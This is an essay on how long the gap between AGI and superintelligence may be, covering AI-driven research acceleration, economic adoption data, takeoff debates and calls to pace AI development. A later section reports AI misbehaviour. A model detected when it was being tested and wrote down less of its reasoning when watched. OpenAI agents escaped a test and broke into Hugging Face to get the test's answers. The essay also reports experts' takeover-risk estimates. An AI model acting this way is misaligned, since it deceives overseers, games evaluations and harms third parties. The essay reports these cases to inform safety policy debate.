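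| Pace after AGI, compared with the old pace | Time to make ten years of progress |
|---|---|
| Back to the old pace | 10 years |
| 1.4 times | 7.1 years |
| 2 times | 5 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 years |
| 2 times in the first year, then doubling every year | 2.5 years |

In the last row, the first year brings two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the second brings four. The remaining four years' worth takes half of the third year, when the pace is eight times the old one. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, a long gap would shrink but still leave enough time for a government to pass laws and see them take effect. Altman's 2026 forecasts imply a gap of up to two years. Two years would bring four years' worth of progress if the pace doubled once, and six if it kept doubling every year.

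The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects something closer to the last row. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck to prevent it, though he says the estimates could be wrong. He also quotes a newer extrapolation by Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. In the spring, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun.

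Both extrapolations assume that AI will go from helping researchers to replacing them about as smoothly as it has improved at helping them. METR has much weaker evidence for that step than for the doubling, and what it has made public is little more than the "signs of life" its interviewees described.

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist argues that observers have mistaken a one-time gain for a trend. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the best AI available from any company isn't improving four times as fast as it originally did. Anthropic may simply have expanded reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. Nobody credited the 2024 speedup to AI coding agents, which were then too weak to have caused it.

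On this reading, METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes all developers because OpenAI's earlier speedup is already part of the baseline. The reading is also consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. But if those causes produced the original doubling and AI now accounts for 80% of it, either AI replaced them as they faded or the total acceleration grew during the year. METR saw data that might show which happened, but that data isn't public.

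Another version of the one-time explanation concerns Claude Mythos Preview, the much stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that its scores may have jumped because of an unusually large training run, in which case progress would slow again. METR's finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration is evidence against this. Todd had also set a test for Mythos, a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success, but METR measured only a little over three hours in May. The unreleased models have since continued the faster trend on Anthropic's index. When dprkay replotted METR's data, a jump at Mythos fitted well, but only with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

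The index should help settle the question during 2027. If Anthropic had a one-time gain, its scores should keep rising by about 29 points a year or rise more slowly. If AI is driving a feedback loop strong enough to double the pace every year, they should rise by nearly 60 points. However, Anthropic's tests may be too easy to measure such a rise, and only the company will be able to test most of the models that would show it first.

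## Could transformative AI arrive before its economic and social effects?

AI powerful enough to transform society could exist for years before growth or employment figures change much, because firms and institutions may adopt it slowly, as they have most new technologies. People would then have years to adjust to AGI. The figures could also lag because AI improves so quickly that superintelligence arrives while most firms are still learning to use AGI. In that case, the first big changes most people notice may come from superintelligence.

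### Slow adoption

The usual precedent is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David described its spread in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half only around 1920, and factory productivity didn't surge until the following decade.

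Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which turned the same overhead shafts and belts. The big savings came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work, fit them on one floor and stop one without stopping the rest. The new layout often required a new building, and an owner whose steam-driven factory still made money had little reason to pay for one.

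Measured productivity can even fall after a major technology arrives. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson point out that firms must invest in new methods and training before a technology pays off, and that official statistics miss much of this investment. Suppose a firm moves 10 of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI. Measured output falls by about 10% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls too, although the firm is building something valuable. A few years later the new methods raise sales, and the statistics then overstate the improvement because they left out the investment in the redesign. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J. After counting the missed investment that accompanied computers and software, the economists calculated that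 American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use the products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also warn that the number of users is a poor measure of adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

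AGI might spread faster than the electric motor because it needs no new building. A system that can do a remote worker's job could use the same email and software as the person it replaces, and could also help redesign the firm. But slow steps limit firms just as they limit research. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written debate from early 2026 by Burry, Clark and colleagues, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives the example of a team that can write ten times as much code but review it only twice as fast.

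Slow adoption would delay AGI's economic and social effects whether superintelligence followed one year later or thirty.

### AI that improves faster than it spreads

AI companies are the first users of their own strongest systems. They can use a new model for research without waiting for customers or regulators, and METR's measurements at Anthropic in 2026 included models that the public couldn't use.

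In his 2023 forecast, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. By the time AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, it would be doing more than 20% of AI research, which would speed up the rise from 20% to 100% of cognitive work. This is one reason he expects that rise to take only about three years. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, he gives a 50% chance that it takes less than three years, but only a 30% chance when he measures from 20% to 100% of AI research instead. The 20% and 100% thresholds refer to work that AI *could* do, and firms might not yet have given it any of that work.

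A shortage of chips could widen the difference between what AI can do and what firms use it for. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that all the world's computing power could do the work of only about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities, roughly 3% of the world's workforce. A company with the first AGI would probably divide its chips between renting the AGI to customers for revenue and using it to build something better. Every chip it kept for research would slow AGI's spread and might bring superintelligence closer.

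This second argument works only if the gap is short compared with the time adoption takes. If AGI spreads evenly over five years and superintelligence arrives two years after AGI, adoption of AGI will be 40% complete by then. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The gaps of 14 months and two years match Altman's 2026 forecasts, the six-year gap is the distance between the midpoints of his earlier forecasts, and the thirty-year gap is the median from the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

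| Time for AGI to spread fully | 14-month gap | 2-year gap | 6-year gap | 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 23% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 years | 12% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 30 years | 4% | 7% | 20% | 100% |

Assuming an even pace overstates early adoption, because technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first and fastest in the middle. If adoption follows such a curve from 1% to 99% over five years, it reaches about 8% after 14 months and 29% after two years.

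The calculation also assumes that capability doesn't depend on adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. They argue that much of what an organization knows is in its employees' heads, and that AI can learn it only by working there. Slow adoption would then slow AI's progress too, and superintelligence couldn't get far ahead of ordinary use. Their argument is stronger for management or nursing than for AI research, where the company building the AI already has the experts, records and computers. A system could therefore become superhuman at AI research without working in other organizations, but still need that experience to meet a definition of superintelligence that covers nearly every field.

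### The older dispute about economic warning

AI researchers argued over the order of events well before today's systems existed. In 2018, Paul Christiano predicted a "slow takeoff" and proposed a test for it, recorded by AI Impacts: world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the world's usual rate. Christiano's slow takeoff would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

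Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of any machine is easier to build and has almost as much impact. Before an AI that could double economic output in one year, there should be a weaker one that could double it in four years. In his view, a "slow" takeoff meant that AI would change the world earlier, because weaker systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones arrived.

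Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, rejected this in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He expected world output to stay close to its trend until superintelligence abruptly broke it. He argued that a system with 95% of the necessary technology need not have even 10% of the effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but have never got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano had answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, while engineers improve AI to be useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly.

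Yudkowsky's argument also relied on slow adoption. He argued that an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little, because other steps take most of the time, and that a good self-driving car earns nothing until officials allow it on the road. He thought AI would reach superintelligence before weaker systems had overcome such obstacles. Someone who agrees with him about vaccines could still agree with Christiano if they expect AI to improve slowly enough for the approvals to come through before superintelligence arrives.

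In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that GDP is the wrong measure and that people should instead care about when they lose the ability to steer events, which could happen years before or after growth accelerates. He cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. A critic replied that growth in 1700 was already fast by historical standards. Kokotajlo answered that by then it was too late for anyone else to change the outcome. He acknowledged that some other historical analogies might suggest the opposite order.

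The dispute can now be partly tested. If world output first doubles in a single year in 2031, Christiano's prediction requires it to have doubled between about 2027 and 2031, and growth should be clearly abnormal by 2028. If superintelligence arrives by 2028 and transforms the economy within a year or so, there is hardly any time for the four-year doubling to come first, so early dates for superintelligence fit badly with his view that the economy will give warning.

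### What the figures show

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That was the fastest in three years, but single quarters are noisy. Growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, and it was 2.5% and 2.2% in the first two quarters of 2026, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). Over the four quarters, the economy grew by about 2.3%, which is unremarkable.

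Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better test of whether AI is helping people produce more. US productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports faster growth in the two previous years, with revised figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. Productivity growth therefore slowed over the period in which AI went from winning student mathematics contests to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

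US productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it. Quarterly figures are even less helpful. The annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026 is lower than the 4.9% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first reported for the same quarter of 2025. The newest productivity figures also predate the latest upward revision to growth, so the bureau may well raise them.

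### Building AI and benefiting from it

Much of AI's visible economic effect so far comes from building it. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports a first estimate that US investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, while housing investment fell. *US-Wirtschaft wächst im dritten Quartal um 3,4 Prozent* (Putzier, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects US AI investment to reach 1.9% of GDP.

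This spending adds less to GDP than it seems to, because much of it buys imported chips. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and subtract imports. When a company installs a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, imports rise by $30,000, and GDP doesn't change. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026) reports that trade took 3.21 percentage points off third-quarter US growth, about 2.6 of them from imports, and links the drag to AI hardware from Asia and Mexico. Some of those imports were ordinary consumer goods. The buildings, wiring and software that American workers supply do count toward GDP.

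None of this measures what AI does once it is running. If every data center finished in 2026 proved useless, GDP for 2026 would look much the same. The investor Michael Burry, who foresaw the 2008 mortgage crisis, doubts that the returns will justify the spending. In the debate with Clark, he said that ChatGPT's uses had been limited from the start to search, cheating by students and coding, yet it had prompted trillions of dollars in investment.

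AI can also raise GDP indirectly through consumer spending. Spending grew at a rate of 4.2% in the third quarter, and Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes the growth mostly to richer households, whose shares had gained value before a recent sell-off in AI stocks. If people spend more because they expect AI to be profitable, GDP rises even if AI never becomes profitable.

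The output of particular industries is a closer measure of real gains. The information industry, which includes software and data processing, contributed 0.52 percentage points of the second quarter's 2.2% growth, almost a quarter of the total. The industry also includes film, broadcasting and telephone companies, so AI's share was smaller by an unknown amount.

### Jobs, adoption and revenue

There is no sign of mass unemployment. The American economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Professional and business services, which include many jobs that AI could in principle do, gained 17,000. First-time claims for unemployment benefits were at a 57-year low. In 2025, Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. That period runs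 until 2030, but so far unemployment has fallen.

Young workers may be an exception. The evidence reviewed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is worth taking seriously but too mixed to blame AI with confidence. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was unrelated to whether employers had adopted AI, which suggests another cause. Other research found that employment in exposed industries had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages had not fallen.

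The share of output that goes to workers fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. We would expect the share to fall if machines were taking over work, but it was already falling long before generative AI.

Only about 9% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025, according to a Census Bureau survey. AI companies' revenue suggests that use has risen steeply since. By Todd's figures, the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, though Todd doubted that it could sustain that pace with the chips available. Part of the apparent acceleration arose because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, became a larger share of the total.

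Todd likes revenue as a measure because customers are spending real money. But revenue measures what customers pay, which can differ enormously from what they gain. In Todd's example, an hour-long coding task costs 30 cents with AI and $30 with a person. A firm that switches to AI gets the same code for $29.70 less, and recorded spending falls by that amount unless the programmer finds other work.

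These figures are consistent with the bottom of a J-curve, the early stage of a rapid takeoff, or a technology that will disappoint, and it's too early to tell which.

### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts of American economic growth, first without assuming any pace of AI progress, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, writes prize-worthy books, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all of this as cheaply and reliably as people do.

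| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their overall growth forecast is above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calculates that growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline, or 10 million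 jobs.

Even so, these numbers are modest for a world in which machines outperform people at most things. Christiano's slow takeoff requires growth of 19% a year, while the economists' median estimate of the growth rate with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded in the rapid scenario is 7%.

The LEAP panel's forecasts are broadly similar. By spring 2026, 53% of the experts who had answered twice thought that AI's impact by 2040 would most likely resemble electricity's, up from 38% nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Electricity transformed daily life without lifting American growth far above its long-run trend, so this forecast is consistent with growth of 2% or 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* describes an earlier round, in which the median expert expected the value of top AI companies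 to rise from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million by the end of 2030. They expected recent entrants to the workforce to make up about 7% of new hires at big technology companies until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. They also saw a 50% chance of there being three companies by the end of 2032 that were each worth $10 billion and had no more than five full-time employees.

### Are the growth forecasts too low?

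Economists who expect much faster growth point out that the supply of workers has always been limited. If AI and robots can replace people at nearly everything, firms can add workers by buying machines, and the extra output pays for more machines. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give explosive growth by 2100 about a 50% chance if AI can broadly replace human labor.

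By contrast, Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. His estimate covers the AI available at the time and firms' realistic uses of it, so it doesn't contradict Korinek's, which describes a world after AGI. Some economists also point to Baumol's cost disease. As AI makes some things very cheap, people spend more of their income on things it can't improve, and slow productivity growth in those sectors holds back growth across the economy.

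Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how capable AI will get. LEAP's experts have a record of underestimating AI's abilities. In late 2025, for example, they expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But that record is little evidence of whether they also underestimate the effects of a given level of ability. Cautious forecasts about mass unemployment have been right so far.

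The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks he disagrees with the survey's median mostly about how fast AI will spread, and he expects obvious effects on the whole economy by about early 2030. His view is a reasonable challenge to the near-term forecasts, though slow adoption is also a good defense of them. Slow adoption is a much weaker defense of the forecasts for the late 2040s. Electric motors went from under 5% of factory power to half in about twenty years. By 2045, the AI in the rapid scenario would have had at least fifteen years to spread, without having to wait for a continent to be wired, as electric motors did in the 1890s.

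The forecasts for the 2040s also don't account for the gap, because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 and nothing after that. If superintelligence followed within a few years, it would have existed for a decade or more by 2045, and growth of 3.5% would mean that it had barely affected the economy. Forecasters may have assumed that it wouldn't arrive or that governments would restrict it, or they may not have considered it. The final sample also included only 121 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, though adjusting for the economists' experience and location made little difference to the results.

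### Does the world go on "mostly the same way"?

In December 2024, Altman said that after AGI, "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way, things grow faster", according to TIME. So far, the first part of his prediction has been more accurate than the second. AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, while unemployment has fallen and the economy has grown at its usual speed.

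This is only indirect support, because it concerns AI that many people wouldn't call AGI. Even if Greg Brockman was right to date AGI to about September 2026, official growth figures so far cover less than a month since then. Mathematics is also a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, told Patel that AI might solve it by connecting two fields it already knew deeply. Office work rarely requires connecting fields such as quantum physics and number theory, and an employer who finds AI poor at video editing needs it to improve in other ways.

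Altman will probably be right that life will go on in mostly the same way for a year or two after AGI, as long as adoption is slow. If AGI spreads at a steady rate over thirty years, adoption will be only 7% after two years. But if it spreads over five years, adoption will be 40% after two, and life will change substantially. If AGI does half of all work once fully adopted, it would already be doing a fifth, equivalent to more than 30 million American jobs.

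Altman's two predictions, that the world would stay mostly the same and that there would be "a long continuation" before superintelligence, are also hard to reconcile. A long gap gives AGI time to spread and change the world before superintelligence arrives. The world may well look the same throughout a short gap, but that would contradict his prediction of a long continuation. The predictions can both be true only if adoption takes much longer than even a long gap, or if AGI is too expensive or unreliable to replace many people. His 2026 forecasts make it easier to believe that the world will stay mostly the same until superintelligence, but harder to believe that the gap will be long.

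### Why quiet statistics don't show that AGI is far off

Growth figures would look ordinary until quite late even if AI were about to transform the economy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can fully replace people and its output triples every year. The table applies this model, holding human output constant so that all growth comes from AI.

| Year | AI output at the end of the year, compared with human output | Growth in total output during the year |
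|---|---|---|
| 4 years before AI equals human output | 1% | 0.8% |
| 3 years before | 4% | 2.4% |
| 2 years before | 11% | 7% |
| 1 year before | 33% | 20% |
| AI equals human output | 100% | 50% |
| 1 year after | 300% | 100% |

This is roughly the slow takeoff that Christiano described. If human output also grows a little, total output doubles over the four years before AI produces as much as everyone on Earth combined, and then doubles again in one year. Yet at the start of those four years, AI would add only 0.8 percentage points to annual growth, and revisions to the official figures can be larger than that. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) put third-quarter growth at 3.4% in October, 0.9 points below the estimate published a month later.

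In this model, firms use AI as soon as it can do the work. If they adopt it more slowly, AGI could exist years before the milestone in the first row of the table. A system that a company uses only for its own research might add almost nothing to GDP, even if it were better than any scientist.

If firms everywhere were already using an AI that could replace most office workers at a tenth of the cost, employment, wages or productivity would have changed far more than they have. So either no such system exists or firms have hardly begun to use it. Someone trying to date AGI needs to know which is true, but can't tell from ordinary growth figures.

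Some prices might move earlier than GDP. In spring 2026, renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour. Todd guesses that if AI could fully replace a remote worker, companies would bid the rental price up toward an office worker's wage, around $50 an hour, because chips would be scarce. The price of computing power had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Todd couldn't tell whether this was the start of a trend or a brief shortage caused by the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools.

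## Do the serious risks wait for superintelligence, and can the gap be lengthened on purpose?

At DealBook in December 2024, Altman said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment". If so, a long gap before superintelligence would let people learn to control AI while their mistakes still did little harm. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test, and Altman was calling for slower progress.

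### Why the worst dangers might come later

Altman didn't say which concerns he meant. He can't have meant all of them, because a month later he said he expected serious, or potentially serious, short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, TIME reported. His claim makes most sense for loss of control, in which AI pursues its own goals and people can't stop it. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

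People can supervise a system about as capable as they are, notice when it goes wrong, and retrain it or switch it off. A system that outthinks its supervisors might hide its mistakes or resist correction. Altman also argued that the only appropriate way to deal with the risks was to "ship product and learn", and a longer gap leaves more time to do that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei compares safety research on the models of 2023, which were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

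This argument holds only if tests reveal how a system really behaves. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Models therefore seem to become harder to learn from as studying them becomes more important. Supervising an AGI would also be harder than supervising a person of equal ability, because a company could run millions of copies.

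### The July incident and Christiano's warning

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when OpenAI's staff made contact. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". In August the company called it a "warning shot", according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman called it OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

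OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security failure. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks, meaning methods their developers didn't want. Better security would therefore fix only part of the problem.

By Altman's account, this happened before AGI. The agents had to be very good at hacking and willing to cheat, but they didn't need human-level ability in every field. A system with such uneven abilities can be dangerous long before it counts as AGI. The scenario Amodei described in September wouldn't require superintelligence either. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could run to hundreds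 of billions of dollars.

The incident counts against Altman's claim about when safety problems begin, but it fits his view that early failures are survivable. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said that this and similar events had caused "very small-scale harms". He added that the same failures in very powerful systems might be irreversible.

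In November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped for much better, but still thought the risk was exceptionally high with realistic government responses (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

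Christiano said that no quantitative model supports any particular number. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). "High risk" could mean 15% or much more, so it is unclear how far his view had moved. Over two months, he did raise his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating, from one-half to about two-thirds.

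His warning is mainly about superintelligence. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports him saying that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. Such systems would easily pass Altman's tests for superintelligence, so Christiano and Altman can agree that the worst danger comes after AGI. But Christiano's three years end in November 2029, and Altman forecasts early superintelligence in 2028, so there might be little time to learn from AGI before superintelligence arrives. Christiano also saw some risk within 6 to 12 months, which would leave even less time.

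### OpenAI's argument for an early start

In February 2023, OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* why it wanted a gradual transition. AGI could come soon or late, and the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI soon with a slow takeoff. They argued that a slow takeoff would give researchers time to solve safety problems by experiment and society time to adapt, and that an early AGI would make a slow takeoff more likely because the world would have fewer spare computers for it to use at once. They also expected companies to coordinate more easily if AGI came soon.

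The point about computers holds only if AGI arrives before companies build them. OpenAI's spending on computing rose roughly fiftyfold between 2022 and 2025, and an AGI completed at the end of 2026 would have far more computing power available than one completed in 2023. An early AGI would also have more easy software improvements left to find, which could make the takeoff faster.

Reaching AGI earlier lengthens the gap only if the date of superintelligence stays the same. If superintelligence comes in 2035 regardless, AGI in 2026 gives nine years to prepare and AGI in 2033 gives two. But if superintelligence always comes 14 months after AGI, reaching AGI earlier makes both arrive sooner and leaves less time to prepare for either.

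In the same post, OpenAI also expected AGI to speed up its own development in the final stages, and thought developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

### Calls to slow down or stop

Anthropic called for a slowdown or suspension in early June 2026, and Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

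Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, as it was helping to build its successors, and because the July incident could have happened at any leading company. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but more slowly. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

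Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also expressed support, but President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a race driven by profit was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning.

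Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, and the podcast The Long Game dates the act itself to September 23. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the act would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements.

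In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people would use the term AGI for a system that only matches humans. The act would therefore stop development before the gap began, and anyone who agrees with Greg Brockman that AGI has arrived could argue that it would ban existing models. A rival bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would only have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

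Governments have since taken smaller steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei welcomed a White House accord with the industry, which encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, and a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. He still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable". But he proposed a law that would make companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar replied that Congress had to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

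A waiting period before each new generation of AI could lengthen the gap considerably. Suppose superintelligence is five generations after AGI and each takes three months to build, for a gap of 15 months. Waiting 60 days before each generation would add ten months, and waiting 90 days would add 15, doubling the gap. If AI cut the building time to one month, the gap would be five months without the waiting period and 15 to 20 months with it, so the waiting period matters most in the fastest takeoffs. It would do less if companies could keep improving the next model with older AI while they waited.

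Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which would add little more than two months over five generations. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either promise, and that the company released new products throughout the autumn.

### Competition and shared fear

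Each company has a reason to let another slow down first. A company that holds back a model can lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival within weeks. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Yet OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, thinks warning shots like the July incident have made agreements between American companies more viable.

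States face a harder version of the same choice because no government can enforce an agreement between them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the outcome depends partly on how much the winner gains and how much harm a loss of control would do. A simpler calculation shows why both matter. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth nothing, and a joint pause is worth 50 to each. If either state races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both, as in Christiano's September estimate for three years. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

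| What the two states do | Value to the first state if a catastrophe costs it 100 | Value if a catastrophe costs it 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 |
| It races and the other pauses | 70 | 25 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −17.5 |
| It pauses and the other races | −15 | −60 |

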